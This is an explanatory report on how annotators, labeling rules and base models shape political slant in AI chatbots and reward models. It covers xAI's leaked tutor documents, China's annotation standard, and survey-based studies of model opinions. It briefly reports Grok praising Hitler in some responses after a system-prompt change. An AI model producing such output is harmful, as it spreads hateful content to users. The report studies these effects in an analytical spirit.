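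This risk comes from gold questions whose "correct" answer is politically contested, and many other checks carry little of it. Ali and colleagues told participants to select "Neutral" if they were reading carefully, which tests attention rather than opinion. They removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing such checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform ratings. The study of self-driving cars required participants to strongly prefer clips of good driving. Learning the expected answer can also be useful when annotators are factually wrong, as with the question about South Africa's president.

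Some evidence suggests that annotators adjust their labels to what they think a system needs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their behavior when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

Fieldwork suggests that managers and clients have a similar influence. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two companies that label images. They found that the priorities of people above the annotators strongly shaped how the annotators interpreted the data, and that the annotators largely accepted the imposed categories without question.

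Time pressure, which many workers reported in the Communications Workers of America survey, probably adds to this, because the answer that passed review last time is an easy guide for someone in a hurry. But this evidence is indirect, because none of these studies gave annotators a politically slanted answer key and measured how their other labels changed.

### Who decides under strict guidelines

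In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators who followed detailed guidelines agreed with one another much more than annotators who gave their personal opinions. A supplier accused of hiring partisan annotators could cite this result as evidence that its guidelines leave them little room for their own politics. But the guidelines then become the main influence on the labels.

To see the size of the change in the worked example, suppose annotators follow a clear rule in 90% of territorial pairs and their own preference in the rest. The table shows how often X wins.

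| Guideline | 20% of pool from A | 60% of pool from A |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 52% | 66% |
| Rule favors Y | 5% | 7% |
| Rule favors X | 95% | 97% |

With a rule in place, tripling A's share of the annotator pool changes the result by one or two points, while reversing the rule changes it by 90. The annotators' nationality no longer matters much, but the nationality and politics of whoever wrote the rule may matter a great deal.

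As with a rubric, though, people can read a written rule and object to it. Before anyone labels anything, the consortium's members could negotiate a sentence about how to begin answers on disputed territory. They would have much more trouble negotiating over the private opinions of several hundred annotators.

No guideline covers every case. A rule to name the governing state first doesn't settle which state to name first when two states each govern part of a territory, as in Kashmir. If the agency's reviewers decide such cases one by one, annotators will learn from their decisions. The guidelines that the other members approved would then be only some of the rules annotators follow.

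Annotators' biases can also survive explicit instructions. Röttger and colleagues cite work by Sap and colleagues (2019), in which targeted instructions reduced but did not eliminate racial bias in hate speech labels. They therefore recommend a diverse group of annotators even when the guidelines prescribe the answer.

The consortium could instead ask annotators for their opinions and accept the disagreement, but doing this well is expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that getting a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. One study they cite had 641 annotators but only 15 items.

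A developer can also apply a single rule and still keep a record of disagreement. Xu and colleagues compare this to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also publish dissenting opinions. In the consortium, the agency could ask each annotator which answer the rule requires and, separately, which answer they prefer. The developer would train on the first response, and the members could use the second to see how far the rule departs from the annotators' own opinions.

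## Labeling rules that have become public

Developers rarely publish the rules their annotators follow on political topics, and most known examples come from leaks to journalists. However, OpenAI and Meta described some of their early instructions in research papers, and China has a national standard for annotation. When assessing any set of rules, it helps to know who wrote it, how it treats politics, who reviews the labels, and whether anyone has measured its effect on a model.

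### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, calls its annotators tutors. In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described internal xAI documents and the accounts of seven current and former employees. Five workers said new tutors had to read a training document with ten principles for rating Grok's answers. Some of these would suit almost any chatbot, such as "be unbiased" and "do not moralize, preach, or judge". Others fit Elon Musk's idea of Grok as an alternative to "woke" competitors, such as not following popular narratives uncritically.

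xAI defined wokeness in this document as attention to important social issues, especially racial and social justice, and described it as "a breeding ground for bias". Tutors had to look for it in Grok's answers. xAI also wanted Grok to avoid some topics unless the user raised them, including racism, Islamophobia, antisemitism, and activism on politics and climate.

A general onboarding document barred Grok from imposing "an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and from claiming that "both sides have merit when, in fact, they do not".

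The training document included sample answers, each with xAI's verdict. The table shows four of them. The "one-drop rule" is an old American doctrine that counted anyone with a single African ancestor as black.

| Question | Grok's answer | xAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What is the US government doing about the border crisis? | Listed five kinds of government measures | Violation: left out the government's critics |
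| Is it possible to be racist against white people? | Yes, but racism is often systemic, so the impact may differ | Violation: the answer should have been "a hard yes" |
| What is your opinion of the one-drop rule? | Gave its history and called it antiquated and overly simplistic | Shining example: comprehensive and factually sound |
| What is your opinion of Disney's diversity quota? | Said it could help create meaningful representation | Violation: gave an opinion after claiming to have none |

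xAI faulted Grok for not giving different viewpoints equal value in the border example, but for adding a second viewpoint in the example about racism. Both questions could be answered completely without another viewpoint: "yes" answers whether such racism is possible, and the list of measures answers what the government is doing. A tutor couldn't predict both verdicts from the principle "be unbiased" and would have to learn from the examples which topics need another side.

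Other examples are less contentious. When asked whether misgendering people or a nuclear war would cause more harm, Grok was supposed to explain that misgendering can be hurtful but that the scale of the harm is very different.

Four workers felt xAI's methods heavily favored right-wing beliefs. One described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT" and thought the training process was designed to filter out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had worked in the industry before, called it "very normal work". xAI didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment. The documents are better evidence than the workers' impressions, and only one worker made the claim about filtering. If it's true, xAI's guidelines also affected which annotators stayed.

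Late in 2024, xAI started a project on "political neutrality". Tutors challenged Grok on subjects such as feminism, socialism and gender identity, then adjusted its responses. They were to watch for creeping political correctness, including the unprompted use of terms like LGBTQ+. They also taught Grok to be open to unproven ideas that others might dismiss as conspiracy theories.

These instructions are aimed mainly at bias on one side, but that doesn't prove they made Grok biased towards the other. If the model leaned left to begin with, as most of the reward models tested by Fulay and colleagues did, correcting only left-leaning answers could bring it closer to the middle or push it past. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher who has studied annotation, told Business Insider that he saw xAI's method as a reaction to companies like Google.

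xAI also collected preferences about pictures. For each prompt, tutors picked at least two of eight AI-generated images, many of which showed Donald Trump, Musk or Kamala Harris. Four of the ten images that xAI gave tutors as examples were explicitly political, including a red mountain with the text "Trump landslide". xAI told the workers that the images came from users' requests on X, so the political content may reflect what those users wanted. As the previous section explained, people who write text for a dataset often copy patterns from the examples they see, but nobody seems to have tested whether examples like these affect which images tutors prefer.

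Business Insider's report doesn't cover who reviewed the tutors' labels, who settled disagreements, or where the tutors came from. It therefore provides evidence about the labeling rules but hardly any about the tutors' nationality.

### What a test of Grok can show

*The New York Times* asked Grok questions from an ideology survey and tracked how its answers changed. According to the *Times* passage quoted by the data visualization blog FlowingData (2025), more than half of the answers had moved to the right by July 11, 2025, particularly on the government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

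The tutor documents alone don't explain this pattern well. The known examples focus heavily on race, gender and diversity, so if the tutors' labels had been the main cause, answers about discrimination should have been among the most likely to move right. The labels may still have had some effect, because those answers might have moved further left without them.

The test can't settle the matter mainly because of the system prompt, the instructions on how the chatbot should behave that the company places before every conversation. Preference labels influence a model through training, but a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes and change the answers without collecting new labels. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* on July 8, three days before the end of the period that FlowingData quotes, that xAI had instructed Grok to assume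 that viewpoints from the media are biased. That same week, according to PolitiFact, Grok praised Hitler in some responses and xAI temporarily took it offline.

New training data could also have shifted the answers. Musk had asked users of X for facts that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". According to a commentary published by CBS News, nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the submissions or how it checked them.

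To isolate the tutors' influence, a researcher would need the two-copy comparison described earlier, with the same system prompt for both copies. Comparing Grok in May with Grok in July can't isolate it, however many questions the test includes, because the system prompt changed in between. The same is true of any chatbot whose system prompt changes between tests.

### China's national standard

China has written annotation rules into a national standard. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came out for comment in April 2024. The final version, GB/T 45674-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025). The government issued it on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1. The full Chinese text is public.

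Three state-linked institutes drafted the first version. The listed drafters of the final version also include universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. Some of the developers who follow the standard therefore helped to write it. The "T" in GB/T means that a standard is recommended, not mandatory.

A companion standard on the safety of AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has similar rules for annotation. One of its stated purposes is to support the registration of services that can shape public opinion, so developers have a practical reason to comply. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) still question how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and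 release models so quickly.

The annotation standard explicitly covers preference labels, which it defines as scores or rankings of several responses to the same prompt. It divides the work among four roles:

- Annotators write or rate the responses.
- Reviewers check the quality of the labels.
- Arbitrators decide the final label when annotators disagree.
- Supervisors oversee the whole process and check samples of everyone's work.

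The draft barred anyone from holding more than one of these roles in the same task, which would have stopped annotators from approving their own labels and reviewers from ruling on disputes over their own rejections. The final standard still bars annotators from approving their own labels, but it lets one person both review and arbitrate. It also lets the organizer either discard a disputed label or send it back for relabeling. In the worked example about the Falklands, discarding labels unevenly had the same effect as recruiting more annotators from the labeling state.

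Separating the roles helps against careless or dishonest individuals but does little against a slant shared by the whole organization, because all four people may have the same employer and apply the same rules. Neither version has a nationality requirement for annotators. Annotators must pass a test before they can work, and in the final version it covers relevant laws as well as their ability to recognize risky content. Those who fail a later retest can lose their qualification.

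### The list of political risks

The standard separates "functional" labels, which teach a model to do a task, from "safety" labels, which teach it to avoid harmful responses. Appendix C of the draft lists 31 safety risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates "socialist core values", includes inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangering national security and interests, harming the image of the state, and undermining national unity and social stability. It also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violent or obscene content. The other groups cover discrimination, business violations, infringement of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

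The item about the state's image can apply to accurate statements. The list has a separate item for false and harmful information, and an answer about a corruption scandal could harm the state's image without containing any errors. The item about national unity makes answers about Taiwan hard to label, because annotators have to decide whether an answer describes an argument for independence or promotes it.

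The final standard replaces this appendix with a reference to the risk list in the companion standard. That list also has 31 risks, and the two items quoted in the final standard's examples match the draft in wording and position. The political items therefore probably changed little.

Other parts of the draft changed considerably:

| Subject | Draft, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety labels as a share of the total | At least 30% of fine-tuning labels | At least 3% of all labels, as a recommendation |
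| Labels for each risk | No minimum | At least 200, as a recommendation |
| Annotation platforms | Preferably Chinese-made | No preference |
| One person in several roles | Forbidden for all four roles | Forbidden for annotator and reviewer only |

In a dataset of 100,000 labels, the minimum number of safety labels would fall from 30,000 to 3,000. But the new minimum of 200 labels for each of 31 risks would require 6,200 if each label covers only one risk, so at that size it matters more than the 3% minimum.

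Despite the lower share, the political rules apply to more than a small part of the data, because functional labels must also be free of the listed risks. Reviewers sample every batch by hand, and if they find illegal or harmful content, the organizer must discard the whole batch. For safety labels, at least one reviewer must approve each item, and the batch is void if more than 5% fail. In a batch of 1,000, 51 failures would void the other 949 labels too. This gives suppliers a reason to reject doubtful political answers early, even if the standard might allow them.

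The companion standard discourages developers from making models refuse every political question. Models must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to provoke illegal content, and must answer all others. At least 90% of sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 risks.

The worked examples in the annotation standard avoid politics. In one, a user who plans to visit Beijing asks about the city, and the preferred answer is a long, glowing description. In the draft, the rejected answer was also positive but only two sentences long, so an annotator could reasonably have learned to prefer longer and more flattering descriptions. In the final version, the rejected answer contains a clearer mistake, advising the user to go to Nanjing instead.

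The standard also requires some of the records the consortium's members would need. For each correction, the organizer must log who made the original label, who changed it, what each version contained and when each person did the work. A client or outside assessor could use these logs to check whether corrections tend to favor one political side, but the standard doesn't require anyone to do so or to publish the logs.

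Nobody seems to have measured how the standard affects models. Comparing Chinese chatbots from before and after November 2025 wouldn't isolate its effect, because the companion standard builds on technical guidance from February 2024 that developers could already have followed. Developers must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", and filter the rest before training. A chatbot that avoids criticizing the government may therefore have learned this as much from the filtered text as from the labels.

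### Early disclosures by OpenAI and Meta

American developers have published the most about models that are now several years old. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI disclosed its contractors' countries and parts of their instructions, which told them to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI looked for applicants who agreed with its researchers, including about which texts were sensitive. It acknowledged in the paper that it was aligning the model to the preferences of these annotators and the researchers who instructed them, not to human values in general.

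Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 described a similar selection process but gave no breakdown of annotators by country. One of the tests covered sensitive topics and the ranking of answers, and applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the questions.

Companies have good reason to use such tests, since someone who can't recognize a threat or a false claim will produce poor labels. But on contested topics, the tests select people who share the company's view or can work out what it is. An annotator from Manila who passes may then label much like a researcher in California.

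If two answers about the Falklands are both truthful and harmless, neither company's general instructions would determine which is better, so annotators would have to use their own idea of what is helpful.

More recent public statements by developers, such as OpenAI's five kinds of political bias and Google's rule about authoritative consensus (both described earlier), mostly describe how a finished model should behave. They don't show how annotators learn to apply these standards. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told Business Insider in 2025 that not much is known about how companies like OpenAI and Meta train chatbots on polarizing issues. He also said that xAI seemed to be the biggest company actively trying to take a political stance. His view of xAI partly depends on how little is known about the other companies, because it is easier to accuse a company of bias when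 its documents have leaked.

### Rules at a supplier and a subcontractor

Three documents that leaked in 2025 involve companies that label data for others. The magazine *Inc.* found a set of safety guidelines from Surge AI, which hires contractors through a subsidiary to help train models such as Anthropic's Claude. Under the guidelines, as Futurism summarizes them, a chatbot should refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push a "gay agenda", but it may tell a joke about gay people that doesn't insult them. It shouldn't explain how to break into an office building, but it may describe in general terms how burglars avoid security.

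Even the rules about safety have political consequences. Annotators need to know what counts as an insult, and the surveys of offensive comments showed that people in different countries disagree about this. The guidelines also discourage helping with anything "illegal", which Futurism criticizes as vague because laws differ between countries. A contractor in Kenya and one in the Philippines might apply that rule differently unless the guidelines specify which country's law applies.

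Surge told *Inc.* that the document was several years old and purely for internal research. It was last updated in July 2024, only a year before the leak, though it may still have been just for research. The leak doesn't show which clients' models, if any, the guidelines affected.

A second Surge document is more relevant to the consortium. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, Surge had a list of sources that workers on Claude could or could not use. Anthropic told Business Insider that it did not know about the list, which Surge, its supplier, had reportedly created on its own. A similar list for the Falklands could approve British government pages and exclude Argentine ones, or the reverse. Every answer based on the approved pages might be accurate, and the finished comparisons wouldn't reveal that the list existed.

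Journalists could compare two versions of Apple's rules. Politico obtained guidelines that Apple gave to Transperfect, a subcontractor whose workers in Barcelona evaluate answers from Apple's AI system. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* reports Politico's claim that Apple changed its approach to vaccines, elections, Trump, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) after Trump's election. According to MobileSyrup (2025), Apple now wants the system to take more care with such topics. The new version omits an earlier definition of "intolerance".

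Apple and Transperfect deny a change in policy. AppleInsider, which is skeptical of Politico's interpretation, adds that neither denied updating the guidelines regularly. Apple made the changes in March 2025, two months after Trump took office, but the timing doesn't prove that it wanted to please him. A topic can become more controversial after an election, and a company may then treat it more cautiously regardless of who won. Evidence of Apple's motive would have to come from the people who edited the guidelines.

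About 200 people in Barcelona were evaluating answers under these rules. If they followed the rules closely, Apple's decisions about DEI would affect the labels more than the workers' views on American politics would.

The US government now also has some influence over developers as a customer. Its purchasing guidance targets models with "ideological biases or social agendas." The guidance also requires contractors to tell agencies how they train their models, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025).

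### Comparing the rules

| Rules | Author | Treatment of politics | Known review of labels or annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's tutor documents | Developer | Avoid "woke" bias, imposed opinions and false balance | None described |
| Chinese standard | State bodies, institutes and companies | Exclude content that threatens the state, its unity or its image | Reviewers, arbitrators and supervisors |
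| InstructGPT and Llama 2 instructions | Developers | General rules about truth and harm | Tests of agreement with the developer |
| Surge AI's guidelines | Supplier | Limits on hateful and dangerous answers | None described |
| Apple's guidelines | Developer | More care with DEI, elections and vaccines | None described |

The Chinese standard has the widest reach because it applies across an industry and the state backs it. Its risk list can exclude accurate criticism of that state. xAI's rules cover one company's chatbot, and users who dislike the result can switch to a competitor. But anyone can read the Chinese standard, while the public learned about the rules for xAI's tutors only through a leak. The Chinese standard also gives the clearest account among these examples of who may check whose work.

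All of these rules leave some decisions to the people who apply them. The Chinese list doesn't define what harms the image of the state, and xAI's principles don't define what counts as a popular narrative.

### Who decides which claims are settled

xAI's rule against false balance is neutral in its wording, and there are good reasons to have one. An answer that gave equal weight to the claim that the moon landing was staged would mislead the user. The Chinese standard has a similar example about perpetual motion machines, in which the preferred answer explains that they contradict the laws of physics and the rejected one gives instructions for building one. People with very different politics could apply the rule to these questions and reach the same result.

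The rule gives no such guidance about the Falklands, because people can follow xAI's sentence exactly and still disagree about what is settled. An official in London might regard British sovereignty as settled and mark an answer that gives both governments equal weight as false balance. An official in Buenos Aires might object to the same answer because they regard Argentina's title as settled. A UN diplomat might consider only the existence of the dispute settled and reject any answer that plays it down.

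Whoever decides what counts as settled could therefore reverse the rule in practice without changing its wording. In the previous section's example, reversing a clear rule changed an answer's win rate by 90 percentage points.

Developers and governments have suggested different ways to decide. Google's documentation refers to authoritative consensus, but for the Falklands the authorities could be the British government, the Argentine government or the UN General Assembly. The companion standard in China refers to common scientific knowledge and "mainstream perception". The mainstream view of the islands may differ between London and Beijing, whose government backs Argentina's claim.

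Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, told *Wired* that models should adapt to the user and could lean slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote", according to Business Insider. Using the popular vote this way in a territorial dispute would still leave people disagreeing about whose votes count. The Falkland Islanders voted almost unanimously to remain British, but an electorate that included Argentina might give a different result.

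A false-balance rule depends less on the person applying it if it comes with a list of the claims that count as settled and a reason for each. For the Falklands, the consortium's members could probably agree that Britain governs the islands, that Argentina claims them, and that the islanders voted in 2013. They could leave rightful ownership off the list and require answers to attribute each position to its government. They would still have to agree on which fact comes first and how to handle disputes that aren't on the list. If they approved only the sentence about false balance, the labeling agency would make those decisions when it wrote the worked examples.

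## Opinion tests of finished reward models and chatbots

Published and leaked labeling rules cover only a few developers, but anyone can question a finished chatbot. Researchers have often compared models' answers with survey responses to see which groups of people the models most resemble. If a model answered like people in one country, that might indicate who labeled its training data. The consortium's other members could check whether their shared model's answers about the Falklands are closer to those of Argentines or Britons.

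### Matching a model to survey respondents

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed an influential version of this test in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, on subjects from guns to personal relationships. Pew had recorded respondents' backgrounds, so the researchers could see how each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, had answered. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions and recorded the probability each model gave to each option.

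Their measure takes account of the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" to a question with four options that run down to "not at all". A model that always picks the second option is one step away from the group, and a model that always picks the last is three steps away. When answers are mixed, the Wasserstein distance gives the smallest average number of steps that would turn one distribution into the other. With N options, the score is:

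agreement = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

The first model scores 0.67 on this question and the second scores 0. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions.

Models trained only to predict text gave opinions closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. The opinions of OpenAI's models trained with human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated and richer Americans. The table compares davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-003, the newest feedback-trained model in the study.

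| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |

The feedback-trained model agreed less with all four groups, including liberals, but it counts as more liberal because its agreement with conservatives fell further. On most questions it put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree with each other. Preference training with a low β could concentrate probability this way, as in the earlier calculation where a 60% majority became 98%.

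In the breakdown by ideology and income, the shift was clear only in OpenAI's two newest models. AI21's model, which was also trained with human feedback, still resembled the base models. The study compared models as their developers had released them, so other differences in training could explain part of the shift.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions were closest to those of OpenAI's newer models resembled the annotators in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated. They declined to infer who had labeled the data, because OpenAI hasn't published the datasets or identified the annotators behind its commercial models. The test also couldn't have detected the nationalities of most InstructGPT annotators, who weren't American. It used Pew surveys of people in the United States, so the closest match would always be a group of Americans.

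### Models before and after tuning

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) extended the comparison to other countries in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*. They used 245 questions that survey respondents in seven countries had answered. They tested nine open models: two base models, three trained further on example answers, and four finished chat models.

Tuning moved the models' answers towards those of Americans and away from those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. Meta's Llama 2 agreed with Americans 0.3 percentage points more than with Jordanians before tuning, and 4.5 points more in the chat version. The gap between its agreement with Americans and with Chinese people grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. It agreed with Nigerians 2.5 points more than with Americans before tuning, but 3.5 points less afterwards. The other chat models showed similar trends. Agreement with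 Americans didn't change significantly relative to agreement with Germans, Brazilians or Australians.

Only Llama 2 Chat learned from human preference labels, so American annotators could have directly affected the labels for that model alone. GPT-4 labeled the comparisons for the other three, where annotators' nationality may have had an indirect effect if GPT-4 had picked up preferences from OpenAI's own annotators. Another possible source of the slant is the example answers, many of which other language models had written.

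Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Starling, one of the three chat models whose training used GPT-4 labels. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. For each question, the reward model scored 181 answers, each naming a different country. For unfavorable questions, such as which country people never want to visit, they reversed the ranking of the countries.

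On average, the reward model ranked only Morocco above the United States. Its ranking closely resembled that of Americans. Among countries that the polling firm Gallup had asked Americans to rate, the rank correlation was 0.93 with the 2017 poll and 0.85 with the 2023 poll, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Western Sahara, which Morocco claims and mostly controls, ranked near the bottom. GPT-4 labeled the data, although the scores alone might suggest that Moroccans had. The questions ranged from food and tourism to geopolitics, so the scores don't measure a position on the territory's sovereignty.

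The Starling chat model ranked countries much as other models built on Mistral did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that opinionated questions about countries rarely came up in preference training, so the reward model's scores had little chance to influence the chat model's answers to them. A reward model could therefore favor one side of the Falklands dispute without slanting the chatbot's answers, if the training prompts contain no similar questions.

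### Seven reward models and the American South

Elle applied the survey method to seven open reward models. Reward models score answers instead of choosing them, so Elle had each model score every option for a question and converted the scores into percentages. An option's percentage is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of the same term for every option, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. If 40%, 40% and 20% of a group chose those options, the distance between the model and the group is 0.38 and their agreement is 0.81.

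For questions whose options have no natural order, Elle used a different distance, which compares the percentages without counting steps. Elle used 493 of the Pew questions, which have ordered options.

The level of agreement depended mainly on the reward model, but the order of the groups was similar across models. Elle ranked the groups by their agreement with each model. In a Friedman test, the groups' average ranks differed by more than chance would explain if the models' preferences were unrelated (p < 0.001). The average rank correlation between two models was 0.67. People with incomes below $30,000 tended to rank high, and people with extreme political views tended to rank low.

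Elle concludes that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The evidence for this is weaker than the overall correlation suggests. The models ranked income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83) in similar orders, but their rankings agreed much less on education (0.42) and region (0.45), the two traits in the conclusion. Three of the seven models also came from one project, OpenAssistant, so the effects of its training could be counted three times.

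### Why the two results disagree

This result is hard to reconcile with the one from 2023. OpenAI's newest models had resembled educated and well-off Americans, while reward models, which are meant to represent human preferences, resembled nearly the opposite group. If both tests revealed who had labeled the data, the open reward models' annotators would have to be very different from OpenAI's. At least one of the seven reward models in Elle's set, Starling, had no human annotators at the preference stage.

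Santurkar and colleagues tested models that write answers, while Elle tested models that score them. Starling shows that the two kinds of model can have different preferences even when one helped to train the other. The groups that Elle's reward models matched resemble the lower-income, less-educated groups that the base models matched in 2023, so the reward models may have kept some leanings of the models they started from.

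The way Elle converts scores into percentages could also affect the result. Doubling the scores in the example to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the options in the same order, and a developer who also doubled β would aim for the same chat model. But the first option's share would rise from 67% to 87%, and agreement with the group would fall from 0.81 to 0.67. Some of the differences in agreement between reward models may therefore be due only to the size of their scores.

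The size of the scores can change which group seems closest. A reward model that scores three options equally gives each of them a third. Suppose one group splits 40%, 30% and 30% across the options, and another splits 60%, 30% and 10%. The model's agreement is 0.95 with the first group and 0.75 with the second, even though it has no preference. If people with less education give more varied answers as a group, a reward model with weak preferences will appear to share their views. A model like text-davinci-003, which nearly always puts all its probability on one option, won't show this effect.

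### Values that come from the base model

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models keep the leanings of their base models in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that two reward models differed even though one developer had trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

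The new study found a similar pattern in ten leading reward models. Those built on Llama favored words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The underlying Llama and Gemma models differed in the same way, including the versions trained only to predict text.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two shrank early in training, then stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. The researchers needed roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate it. In a smaller follow-up, reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

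These results show that identical labels can produce reward models with different values, so it is risky to infer the annotators' values from the reward model's. The results concern single words about values, so they don't show that a base model's view of a border would last as long. In the consortium, the base model's leanings could also reach the chatbot in another way, because preference training penalizes the chat model for differing from its starting version.

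### Comparing models by country of origin

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found that sympathy for particular countries appears later in training. Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese developers. They wrote 79 scenarios about conflicts between two countries, including sovereignty disputes. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was an accident.

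The researchers filled in the scenarios with different pairs of countries and asked which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. They also swapped the order of the names and cast each country as both aggressor and defender. Their main analysis used the 31 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

Most base models were close to neutral on China. In English, the base version of Qwen 2.5 leaned very slightly against China, while the chat version favored it by odds of about 18 to 1. After the base stage, all three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was Yi, from 01.AI.

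A split at least as uneven as six out of seven would occur by chance about one time in eight, so the count is only suggestive. A test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.03). Among the chat models, only Qwen clearly favored China in English. GLM, another Chinese model, counted as moving towards China only because its chat version was less unfavorable than its base version, and that base version may already have had some later training.

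The test can also miss preferences in base models. Mistral's base version gave almost no probability to either permitted answer, "A" or "B", so its apparent neutrality is weak evidence that it has no preference. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that other base models could have leanings that this format doesn't reveal.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human annotators, although the paper's title attributes the shift to "the humans". Any step the developer took after the base stage could have caused it, including the example answers, preference labels, AI feedback and rules about sensitive topics. The experiment also contains no information about Alibaba's annotators. The earlier work *Value Drifts* found that models mostly formed their values while learning from example answers, so the preference labels may not be the most likely cause.

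General values follow the developer's country less closely than sympathy for China did in this experiment. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compares ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using the World Values Survey and a questionnaire about morality. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the difference only slightly.

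All ten Chinese models gave American-like answers in these surveys, but this is weak evidence that Americans labeled their data. American text in the first stage of training, or example answers from American chatbots, could explain the result more simply. A model can also give American answers about family and morality and still favor China in an invented border conflict, because the two tests measure different opinions.

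### How the format changes the result

Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, had four models rate international policies that he randomly described as backed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. When he asked only for a number, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini rated the same policies much lower when China or Russia was named as the backer. The Chinese model DeepSeek was the main exception. When he also asked for a short justification, DeepSeek marked down Chinese and Russian policies sharply too, while Gemini marked them down less than before. The models' training was the same throughout, so the annotators can't have caused a difference between the two conditions.

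The language of the question also matters. When Bladon and Bent tested Mistral, a French model, it favored France in French and disfavored it in English. But in English it often avoided choosing "A" or "B", so the two results are hard to compare. *We're Cooked!* (2026) cites research by Walker and Timoneda, who found that GPT models' output was more conservative in the languages of more conservative societies and traced this to both training data and filtering. An Argentine who asks about the islands in Spanish might therefore get a more pro-Argentine answer even if no Argentine labeled any data.

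An average score can also hide strong opinions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) had 43 models vote on bills as members of Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a voter survey. The models' average scores were moderate, but their positions were to the left of strong Democrats on some topics and to the right of strong Republicans on others. The paper treats these patterns as dependent on the assigned role, although its main findings largely held without the role instructions.

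An experiment with voters gives another reason to be cautious about opinion-test scores. Conversations with a model told to argue for one side changed people's views on a policy, but ordinary conversations with the same models had no detectable effect. A multiple-choice test can therefore find a slant that doesn't measurably influence users in normal conversation.

### ChatGPT's fondness for "delve"

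People are also tempted to attribute a chatbot's non-political traits to its annotators. ChatGPT became known for overusing the word "delve", and in 2024 some commentators blamed annotators in Africa, arguing that the word is more common in formal English in countries such as Nigeria.

The explanation is plausible because preference training can magnify a small preference, in this case for answers containing "delve". But how often people use a word is only indirect evidence of which answers they choose. Annotators elsewhere might also have preferred "delve", perhaps because it sounds educated.

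The published figures on OpenAI's annotators give the theory little support. In OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT annotators, the largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, with 22% each, and Americans, with 17%, which leaves at most 39% for Africans and all other nationalities combined. The theory could still be right, because OpenAI may have used a different group for later versions of ChatGPT. The word could also have come from the example answers or the original training text.

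Researchers could test the explanation by giving annotators in several countries pairs of answers that differ only in this word. They would also need to count how often each saved version of the model used it. If its use rose sharply during preference training, and African annotators chose it more often than other annotators did, the results would support the explanation.

### Tracing a slant on the Falklands

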